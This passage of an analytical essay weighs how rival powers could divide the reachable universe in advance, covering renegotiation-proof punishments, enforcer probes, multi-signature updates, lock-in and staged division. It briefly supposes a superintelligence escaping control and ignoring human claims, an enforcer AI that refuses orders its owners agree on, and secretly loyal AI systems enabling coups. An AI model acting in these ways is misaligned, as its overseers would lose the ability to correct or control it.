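B has to be careful about what it concedes in return for peace. Powell's argument also covers disputes over things that bring power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. Conceding them makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. B would do better to offer distant galaxies than Mercury, which A could turn into solar collectors.

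*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) notes that in the standard models, rising states keep the peace because peace lets them go on growing. These models imply that B is more likely than A to break the agreement early. But the paper also points out that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. A might also launch early if it feared that B was about to cut off its supply of chips.

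Even if power doesn't shift, the parties have to guard against each other until launch. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if permanent deterrence costs more than trying to remove the threat. A's agreed share is worth 0.12 more than racing and B's is worth 0.08 more, a fifth of the share in each case. A party that had to give up more than a fifth of its share to guard against the other would do better to race.

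### Punishments that both sides would cancel

B could threaten to race if A ever asked for more than 0.6. But if A asked for 0.72, B would get 0.08 by racing and 0.28 by conceding, so A can expect B to give in.

Farrell and Maskin studied this weakness in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), which covers games that two players repeat indefinitely. Suppose A and B decide each year whether to hold back or arm. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They agree to hold back, and to arm forever if either breaks the agreement. This is an equilibrium by the usual test, because a patient player can't gain by departing from it alone. But after a breach, carrying out the punishment would give each player 1 a year, while holding back again would give each 3, so the victim has good reason to overlook the breach and the cheat will gladly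 agree.

An agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it is an equilibrium and no course of play it prescribes is better for both players than another it prescribes. The victim therefore must not lose by punishing a cheater. For example, if A cheats, the agreement could require A to hold back for a year while B arms. B gets 4 that year instead of 3, so it won't agree to skip the punishment. A gets 0, but it complies because arming would bring it only 1 and the punishment would start again. A gains 1 by cheating and loses 3 through the punishment, so it is better off not cheating.

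*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* disproves Farrell's 1983 conjecture that no cooperation in this game could survive renegotiation. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, as long as the punisher profits from the punishment.

For A and B, a suitable penalty would be forfeiting galaxies to the victim, since the victim would want to collect them. A threat to destroy each other's computers is weaker, because carrying it out would hurt both.

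But a fine can't keep A to its agreed 0.6 once A can get 0.72 by racing. Farrell and Maskin's theorem also requires that the victim can hold the cheat below its agreed payoff, whatever the cheat does in response. B can't do that, because A can respond by racing. The theorem further assumes that the players interact repeatedly, whereas one successful launch might decide the outcome permanently.

A jointly built AI could carry out a punishment that hurts both sides. But if it accepts any change that A and B both approve, they can order it to cancel the punishment, and A can foresee this. The threat is credible only if the AI refuses orders that all its owners agree on, including orders they have a good reason to give.

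### Whom the safeguards protect, and from when

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | When protection starts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that follow changes in power | Both parties, if neither knows who will pull ahead | At signing |
| Supermajority amendment | Groups large enough to block a change | At signing |
| Dispersed enforcers | All claimants, including weak ones | When the first probes leave |
| Early physical possession | Parties that can launch, or get someone to launch for them | When their probes have arrived and built defences |
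| Cosmic expansion | Whoever already holds a galaxy | Between typical neighbours, after about 130 billion years |

Shares that follow changes in power work best if the parties agree on them early. Suppose A's expected share of a race is equally likely to rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.3. Fixed shares of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would fail in both cases, because racing would be worth 0.72 to A in the first and 0.56 to B in the second. Instead, they could agree that each will get the value it would then expect from racing, plus half of the avoided waste. A would get 0.82 or 0.34, an average of 0.58, and B would get 0.18 or 0.66, an average of 0.42. On average, both would do better than by racing today. Forethought's *How to make the future better* also suggests temporary or "if… then" agreements on space.

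Nobody can observe an expected share directly, so the formula would need a measurable stand-in such as computing power, which would give each side another reason to build computers as fast as possible. Releasing a tenth of the universe at a time, as the *AI 2040* supplement suggests, creates a similar problem, because the strongest party at each stage could demand most of the next tenth. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* favours later rounds but accepts that people could use what they already hold to enhance themselves, so the rounds would need adjusting to stay fair.

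If A and B vote in proportion to their shares, a simple majority lets A rewrite the division alone. A two-thirds requirement gives B a veto, but it doesn't protect a country with 1% of the votes. That country needs a rule that nobody's share can be reduced without their consent. Neither rule restrains A once it would rather race to launch than accept losing a vote.

Nightwatchmen would guard Tuvalu's galaxies as carefully as A's, and a coup on Earth would not give the plotters control of nightwatchmen that had already launched. Before launch, however, A could refuse to install them.

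Physical possession doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill if defence dominance holds. Once B's caretaker probes have fortified a galaxy, A can't take it, however much A grows at home. Until they arrive, A might overtake them with faster probes, so possession protects B best if B launches when both sides can already build probes that travel close to the speed limit.

Cosmic expansion eventually makes even an overwhelmingly strong rival harmless. A power that rises on Earth later can't contest galaxies that have already passed beyond the reach of a new launch, though powers in neighbouring galaxies still could. Two galaxies 10 million light years apart stay within reach of each other for roughly another 130 billion years, and galaxies in the same cluster never separate, because gravity holds them together. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might be lived after the galaxies have lost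 contact. Owners would then be safe from each other, but nobody outside could help if an owner's own AI took over.

Between signing and launch, B can rely only on formulas and votes, while advances in AI could shift power very quickly. B would be safer if both sides sent caretakers soon after signing and did their long thinking afterwards.

### Accepting updates without accepting forgeries

Distant enforcers may need new instructions. Forethought gives the examples of everyone voting to add a prohibition and of someone discovering a new way to destroy the universe. It warns that an extensive code could block moral and social progress if it is too hard to update, and that rogue actors could alter it if it is too easy to update.

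Digital signatures can stop most forgeries, but a signature doesn't show whether anyone threatened the signer. Suppose ten authorities hold keys. Each has a 10% chance of giving in to threats when someone wants a bad update, and a 10% chance of failing to sign a good one. If these failures are independent, the number of signatures required has the following effect:

| Signatures required | Chance that a coerced update passes | Chance that a good update fails |
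|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | Practically zero |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 9 | Under one in 100 million | 26% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 65% |

A power strong enough to threaten one authority can probably threaten all ten, so requiring six signatures may be a worse compromise than it looks. The enforcers could wait a thousand years before obeying an order, in case the authorities withdrew it. The delay would help against a brief coup but not a lasting tyranny, and it would be dangerous if the message were an urgent warning.

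The enforcers could also handle each kind of update differently. They could check a warning about physics for themselves, so it wouldn't matter who sent it. They could refuse any change to the borders unless the owner's representatives in the galaxy concerned also agreed, since those representatives would be harder for a distant power to threaten. New prohibitions are the hardest case, because a ban on a certain type of factory might prevent a disaster or might be A's way of crippling B.

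Closing the channel almost completely may be safest. Forethought doesn't expect warnings about new dangers to be needed, because scientists will probably have identified those dangers before expansion begins. But a closed channel would prevent people from correcting moral mistakes in the code.

### Whether any claim would survive superintelligence

All these safeguards would be useless against a superintelligence that didn't care who had been promised what. Some people expect a superintelligence to behave this way. They argue that property depends on power, and that owners who lack power tend to lose what they own, as the Aztecs lost their gold to Spain. A superintelligence that could keep the universe has little reason to hand it to people who might later replace it. Even if it respected contracts, it might easily persuade people to sign bad ones. Several AIs might recognise one another's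 property but ignore human claims, much as people ignore the territories dogs mark.

One reply is that respect for property doesn't have to come from human law. Biologists explain animal territories with a model called the hawk-dove game. Suppose a territory is worth 4 and losing a fight costs 10. Two animals that always fight average −3 each. If each fights only when it arrived first and otherwise withdraws, they average 2. Tracking collars show that wolf packs turn back at sharp boundaries. AIs might adopt a similar convention among themselves. But it works only between rivals that can hurt each other, and people may not be able to hurt a superintelligence. The convention in this example also gives the territory to whoever arrives first, which is the rule an advance division is meant to replace.

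Another reply is that a small group might control the superintelligence and divide space among its members to avoid conflict. The person who suggested this still puts more than 90% probability on outcomes where property claims don't matter, because the AI escapes control, obeys a single person, or pursues what it takes to be the good of humanity or some smaller group. Company shares would be an odd basis for the group's division, since many of the largest shareholders would be outside the group. A treaty between the powers able to launch would be a more natural basis.

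Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about existing institutions. They point out that Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis and wanted to replace it, yet wages are now far higher than in his time and political power is more widely spread. They credit liberal institutions, including property rights and democracy, for both changes. But workers had bargaining power throughout that period because industry needed them. If AI does all the work, people may lose that power along with their wages.

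People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. If AIs are allowed to own capital and they invest it better than people do, they will end up with nearly all of it.

Human rulers could cancel claims too. A later government that thought galaxies had sold too cheaply might reverse the sales, as the earlier price estimate assumed, and also shoot down the owners' probes. It couldn't reach probes that had left centuries before, so a buyer who feared such an attack would want to launch early.

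Only some of these doubts count against an advance division. The chance that a superintelligence takes everything whether or not A and B race reduces the value of an agreement and of a race by the same proportion, so the agreement remains the better choice. The doubts matter if they make agreed claims less secure than galaxies won in a race. Suppose there is a chance v that agreed claims become void while galaxies won in a race stay with their winners. B's share is then worth 0.4(1 − v), compared with 0.32 from racing, so B should race if v is above 0.2. The same threshold applies to A.

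## The risk of dividing too early

Whatever protects a division from renegotiation also makes it harder to correct. If A and B sign a bad agreement and build machines that enforce it for billions of years, their descendants may have to live with it. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs in which nobody can any longer change an early choice of values, rules or owners. The argument for holding off runs as follows:

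1. People today are probably wrong about some important moral questions.
2. A division that rivals can rely on is hard to undo.
3. It would devote most of the universe to the values people hold today.
4. Waiting costs little.
5. The parties should therefore wait before they divide anything.

### Whether people would choose better later

Present values almost certainly contain mistakes, and some could matter a great deal. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, since digital minds can multiply faster, use less energy and travel between stars more easily. Nobody has a good answer to what rights digital beings should have, and he expects people to take the question less seriously than they should. Parties that divided the universe now might treat most of its future inhabitants as property.

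But mistaken values are a reason to wait only if waiting is likely enough to improve them. Suppose that settling the universe under present values would achieve 50% of what is possible, and that a century of thought would either raise this to 80% or lower it to 30%. Waiting is then better in expectation only if the chance of improvement is above 40%. Someone who thinks the past few centuries brought moral progress will easily accept that it is. A pessimist might reply that careful reasoning spread partly because the societies that practised it won wars and grew rich. Without such pressure, standards of argument might drift arbitrarily.

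### Whether a division fixes values

After launch, a division could last almost indefinitely if machines can preserve goals for as long as Finnveden and colleagues think. Forethought accepts that its nightwatchman proposal would be "a lock-in event" and is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. A and B could make their agreement easy to revise, but B couldn't rely on it if A could revise it too.

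The argument is weaker where it assumes that a division devotes the universe to present values. A division fixes who owns the galaxies, and owners can change their minds. Suppose 30% of people hold some religious view, and half of them would give it up after a century of reflection. That view would keep 30% of the universe if the parties gave claims to value systems, but its share would fall to 15% if they gave equal claims to people.

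People would still rely on present values to decide who counts as a claimant, how large each share is and what owners may do. Mistakes in these decisions are much harder to repair than an owner's mistaken beliefs. An owner can change their beliefs and use their galaxy differently, but a digital mind that got no claim would have to persuade existing owners to give up part of their shares.

### What waiting costs

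If nobody else could launch, waiting would cost almost nothing, because the expansion of space removes so few galaxies each year. But a truce between rivals can collapse, and the danger adds up:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Practically certain |

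*Introducing Plan A* gives recent examples from arms control. The START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that the parties to an AI treaty should get what they want from it within a decade or two. He adds that dangerous AI will need less and less hardware, so eventually almost anyone could hide a project. The same could happen with probes, and a truce between two powers would then have to hold among dozens.

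Suppose a race would waste a fifth of the universe and the truce has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. By waiting a century, the parties would then lose an eighth of the universe on average, about six million times the loss from expansion. If they had to leave the universe undivided in order to reflect, a century of thought would have to make their use of it 35% better to be worth the risk. That is possible, since people might discover that they had been about to do something terrible. But the parties can also reflect after dividing, without taking that risk.

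AI could shorten the wait, as *AI 2040* assumes. An AI that did moral philosophy a thousand times as fast as people would finish a century's work in about five weeks. People would still need time to decide whether to believe the results. Alexander would let them take longer once trustworthy AIs control weapons such as nuclear missiles. If those AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would wait until then. Waiting is therefore much safer after the parties have solved the enforcement problem, though by then they could also enforce a division.

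### Postponing the decision

*How to make the future better* makes the fullest case for keeping options open. Governments could ban some uses of space resources, limit how much anyone may take, or require many countries to approve a claim. They could also agree on rules that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's or the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

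A trigger lets governments sign without giving up anything yet. But self-copying machines could leave little time between the trigger and the danger. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in less than seven years. MacAskill expects widespread settlement to arrive only a few years after people realise it is coming.

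He also suggests adding a clause to any new space law or treaty that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to anything there. A softer version would allow such journeys only if inspectors could verify that their purpose was scientific. He thinks an advocate could get such a clause adopted without much opposition. It would at least change what governments assume when they start to negotiate, even if it couldn't stop a determined power.

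MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends promoting a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which seizing space resources is clearly illegal. He calls the likely alternative "seizers keepers". If everyone accepted his reading, A could no longer present an early launch as a lawful use of empty space, and other countries would find it easier to unite against A before its probes left. After the launch, A would still have the stars, even if everyone agreed it had taken them illegally. Legal pressure would work best on a government that needed allies or trade, and least on one that expected to need neither after a launch.

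MacAskill also recommends working out a good way to allot space resources in case the present system breaks down. Moorhouse and MacAskill want people to start early on a legal framework for property claims in space. Designing a division is much less risky than signing one, because a design doesn't commit anyone. It also seems prudent, since MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay.

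### Agreements with an end date

Another way to avoid lock-in is to make agreements expire. MacAskill would have major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renewed them. He cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

His modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Starting with temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, since they weren't accepting American terms forever.

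An end date is riskier for a division of galaxies than it was for Intelsat. If A and B fix their shares for only 20 years, and both expect A to be far ahead by then, B has as much reason to race now as if A were free to break the deal. Intelsat's members didn't face this problem, because nobody could permanently take every orbit in the interim.

The parties could instead keep the old shares in force until both agreed on new ones. That would remove the danger, but it would also let whoever benefited from a mistake block its correction. End dates might work better for terms that don't affect how much each party gets, such as speed limits on probes or the legal status of AIs.

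MacAskill also suggests measuring the period by the amount of computation done instead of by the calendar. This makes some sense if AIs do most of the thinking, because ten years might then produce thousands of years' worth of ideas. But a party could then end the agreement sooner by running more computers.

### Bargaining after the winner is known

While A and B wait, they may learn more about ethics, but they will also learn which of them is stronger, and the stronger one will then have little reason to promise the weaker one a fair share. The *AI 2040* supplement's concern that parties might spend these years competing for position also applies here, because an undivided universe gives them something to compete for.

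One possible remedy is to keep the negotiators from learning who is ahead until they agree. Hiding the state of a superpower's economy from its own diplomats would be hard, though AI negotiators might accept such isolation more easily. The parties could also promise that the winner will later use a detailed simulation to work out what they would have agreed to while neither knew the outcome, and will divide the universe accordingly.

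A stranger proposal is that A, after winning, simulates a world in which B won. If the simulation is good enough, A can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation itself, run by B, the real winner, to decide how generous to be. A would then have a selfish reason to be fair. But a winner that doesn't already want to be fair has no reason to take part, and B couldn't force it to. An early promise of fixed shares relies much less on the winner's goodwill.

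### A secure share gives its owner time to think

The strongest argument for dividing early is that it could protect deliberation from competition. People spend some of their effort on deliberation (working out what they want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements) and much of the rest on competition (making money, building industry, campaigning and fighting wars). The pressure to win can push people to adopt the most infectious ideology, or to hand decisions to the first available AI instead of one they have reason to trust.

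A and B could pause competition until they finished thinking, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting, since growth gives an advantage later. Alternatively, each side's AIs could earn money and defend it while its people thought at their own pace. Once the people knew what they wanted, they would tell the AIs how to use the resources.

An advance division would do this for galaxies. If B securely owns 0.4 of the reachable universe, it has 8 billion galaxies whether it thinks for a decade or a thousand years. It can keep those galaxies without adopting the values that make the best conquerors. Secure ownership could therefore make people more willing to change their values, which is the opposite of what the lock-in argument predicts.

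Dividing the universe in advance would not protect the two sides from persuasion. Side A couldn't take side B's galaxies, but it might persuade B's citizens to use them as A wants. Each side would then have a reason to develop more persuasive AI before the other. The two populations could cut off contact for a while, but they would miss each other's arguments, and either might become hostile before they met again. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, though they would have to decide how to distinguish manipulation from argument.

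Secure shares also remove a check on bad reasoning. At present, groups that reason badly tend to lose influence to groups that reason well. With a guaranteed share, a community could hold absurd beliefs for a million years and still control its galaxies, or carelessly build an AI that destroyed the community. Some competition could continue without threatening anyone's territory. For example, societies could compete for residents by being pleasant places to live.

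It is also hard to write a fair division before anyone understands how settlement will work. The parties might therefore prefer to agree on a procedure for setting the shares later. That would keep more options open, but a party that expected an unfavorable result would have a motive to launch first. Guaranteeing each party a minimum share would reduce that motive.

### Owners who use AI to stop thinking

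Some religious owners might use their security to make sure they never change, by having an AI filter what they read or warn them away from doubts. One reader of *AI 2040* expected this to be rare, because it would take someone who was devoutly orthodox and unusually farsighted about AI. Another replied that nobody needs to be farsighted, because among billions of believers someone is bound to try it as soon as it works, and others will copy them to show their own loyalty.

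The reply is convincing about how the practice could start. If one believer in a million tried it and the number doubled every two years, half of all believers would be doing it in about 38 years. But believers wouldn't necessarily show their loyalty in such a permanent way. Many people display their faith by attending services or giving money, and even sincere believers may want their children to be able to learn.

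One pessimist expects failures of reflection, including beliefs that people ask AIs to make permanent, to destroy well over half of the future's potential value. An optimist guesses that errors the wisest people alive could avoid will destroy 10%, and that errors that are harder to avoid will destroy another 10%. There is little evidence for either estimate, since nobody has ever been able to make a belief permanent.

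Postponing the division wouldn't prevent any of this. People could make their beliefs permanent during the wait and then bargain as fanatics who could never compromise. Leaders would also have more reason to do this to their followers while territory was still at stake, because loyal followers are useful in a contest. A division would remove that reason, but it would guarantee each fanatic a share.

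The parties could limit the commitments people may make. One suggestion is to forbid permanent commitments unless the person has some understanding of what they are giving up. Another is to have people ask their AI to act on what they would want after much more thought. Since a person who had thought for a thousand years might seem like a stranger, a cautious AI could simulate many such futures and act only where the simulations agreed. Committed believers might refuse either arrangement, and enforcing it would require an inspector to look closely at their private lives.

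### Dividing some now and the rest later

Several schemes would divide part of the universe early and leave the rest for wiser people to divide later. Each scheme has to prevent a new race for the undivided part.

The *AI 2040* supplement describes a staged release, with a tenth now, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on. If later shares depended on power at the time, a party that expected to decline would want to race at once. Suppose A gets 0.6 of the first tenth but expects only 0.3 of the rest. Its total would be 0.06 + 0.27 = 0.33, below the 0.48 it could get by racing today.

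Leaving a smaller part undivided would be safer. If A gets 60% of what the parties divide now and fears getting only 30% of the remainder, it will wait as long as the remainder is no more than 40% of the universe. If B gets 40% now and fears getting only 10% of the remainder, it will wait as long as the remainder is no more than about 27%. The parties could therefore leave a quarter of the universe undivided. But if a race would waste only 1/1000 of the universe, they could leave no more than about 1/700 undivided.

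The two sides could leave more open if they agreed to split any disputed tranche in the original proportions. A would then be sure of 0.6 overall and could still accept changes it liked. This fallback would give each side a veto over changes, so later generations could correct a mistake only if both sides had come to see it as one.

If each interval between stages were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth of the reachable universe would wait 10 billion years to be divided. On Ord's figures, about 80% of that tenth would be out of reach by then, and the schedule as a whole would lose roughly a tenth of the reachable universe. Caretaker probes could occupy those galaxies early, but a decision from Earth would arrive too late for most of them. A few stages over several thousand years would give most of the benefit of hindsight without this loss.

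*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes assigning the universe in successive outward shells. The first shell would contain fewer than one in 50 trillion of the reachable stars, leaving nearly everything unassigned. If settlers spread slowly from star to star, the parties would have at least a thousand years to agree on the rules for the second shell. But a launcher can aim directly at distant galaxies, so the race for the outermost shell could begin on the first day. Assigning one shell a year would take about 16 million years and lose only 0.3% of the galaxies, while assigning one a century would lose about a quarter.

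If a trustee owned a reserve and could defend it, nobody would gain by launching towards it, but the parties might try to control the trustee instead. If the reserve were a tenth of the reachable universe, whoever captured the trustee would control 2 billion galaxies.

The parties could also fix their proportions now and decide how to use their shares later. A would have 0.6 of the universe, and its citizens could spend centuries deciding whether to fill it with people or forests, or leave it empty. Every part would have an owner, so A and B would have no reason to race.

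| Arrangement | What the parties fix now | What could restart a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The first tenth | Later shares that follow power |
| Outward shells | Almost nothing | Launches aimed at distant shells |
| Reserve | Everything outside the reserve | Control of the trustee |
| Proportions but not uses | Each party's total | Control of a party's government |

Fixing proportions would make each government a more valuable target for a coup. Whoever seized power in A would gain secure title to 12 billion galaxies. MacAskill warns that advanced AI could make coups easier, because a leader could build systems loyal only to that leader or secretly build that loyalty into systems the state relied on. A party could reduce this danger by promising each citizen a minimum personal share from the start. Even so, fixed proportions seem the best of these arrangements, because they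 settle the one thing rivals would race for and leave people free to revise almost everything else.

### Rules for every owner

Leaving uses open would also let owners do terrible things, so most proposals add a few universal limits, such as the bans on torture and slavery in *AI 2040*. *Carving up the future* says it is much too soon to divide even the solar system, but that people can already agree to rule out some futures. Its examples include immortal sadistic dictators, people forced to live forever, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. It acknowledges that even these prohibitions might be less obvious than they seem.

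Short lists like this reduce the harm an early mistake could do. But Forethought warns that rogue actors will find a way around a code that is too minimal.

Even a ban on torture is hard to define. The *AI 2040* supplement asks what counts as a negative experience and whether one might be acceptable if a very good life required it, and it expects superintelligent AIs to help find the answer. A reader objected that AIs that could solve those problems could probably solve most other moral questions soon afterwards, so before negotiating the treaty, delegates should ask them what an ideal civilisation would look like. This is a good argument for a short delay if such AIs are close and both sides trust them, but it gives little guidance to governments that have to stop a race before then.

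Before banning slavery, the parties would also have to decide whether an AI can be a slave. A ban that covers only biological people may leave out nearly everyone who will ever live, but if it covers every intelligent machine that has to work without choosing to, it might forbid the nightwatchmen that are supposed to enforce it. Companies have an interest in the answer, and MacAskill expects them to train AIs not to demand rights, so what an AI reports about its own wishes may be poor evidence.

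Some readers of *AI 2040* would add a right to leave. Within a galaxy, this could protect people from a cruel local ruler, as long as someone else had to take them in. Across millions of light years, it would be of little use unless the owner also had to provide a ship and the treaty reserved places for refugees. The right would not help people whose rulers had designed them never to want to leave.

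Definitions that later generations can amend would avoid some of these problems. Parrack, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, long opposed serious space governance because he feared lock-in and tyranny. He now thinks people might softly lock in definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" and revise them as they learn more. The parties could make it easier to protect a new kind of mind than to withdraw protection from an existing one. But A might abuse this rule by declaring that the machines running B's factories were persons and that B had to release them. An independent court could judge such claims before launch, but after launch each region would need its own judges, and their interpretations would probably diverge.

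End dates suit some of these rules much better than others. A limit on dangerous physics experiments can lapse once galaxies can no longer affect one another, because an accident in one then threatens nobody elsewhere. But Forethought notes that switching off the nightwatchmen at that point would leave no protection against suffering. If a ban on torture lapsed then, people inside a galaxy would lose its protection when nobody outside could help them.
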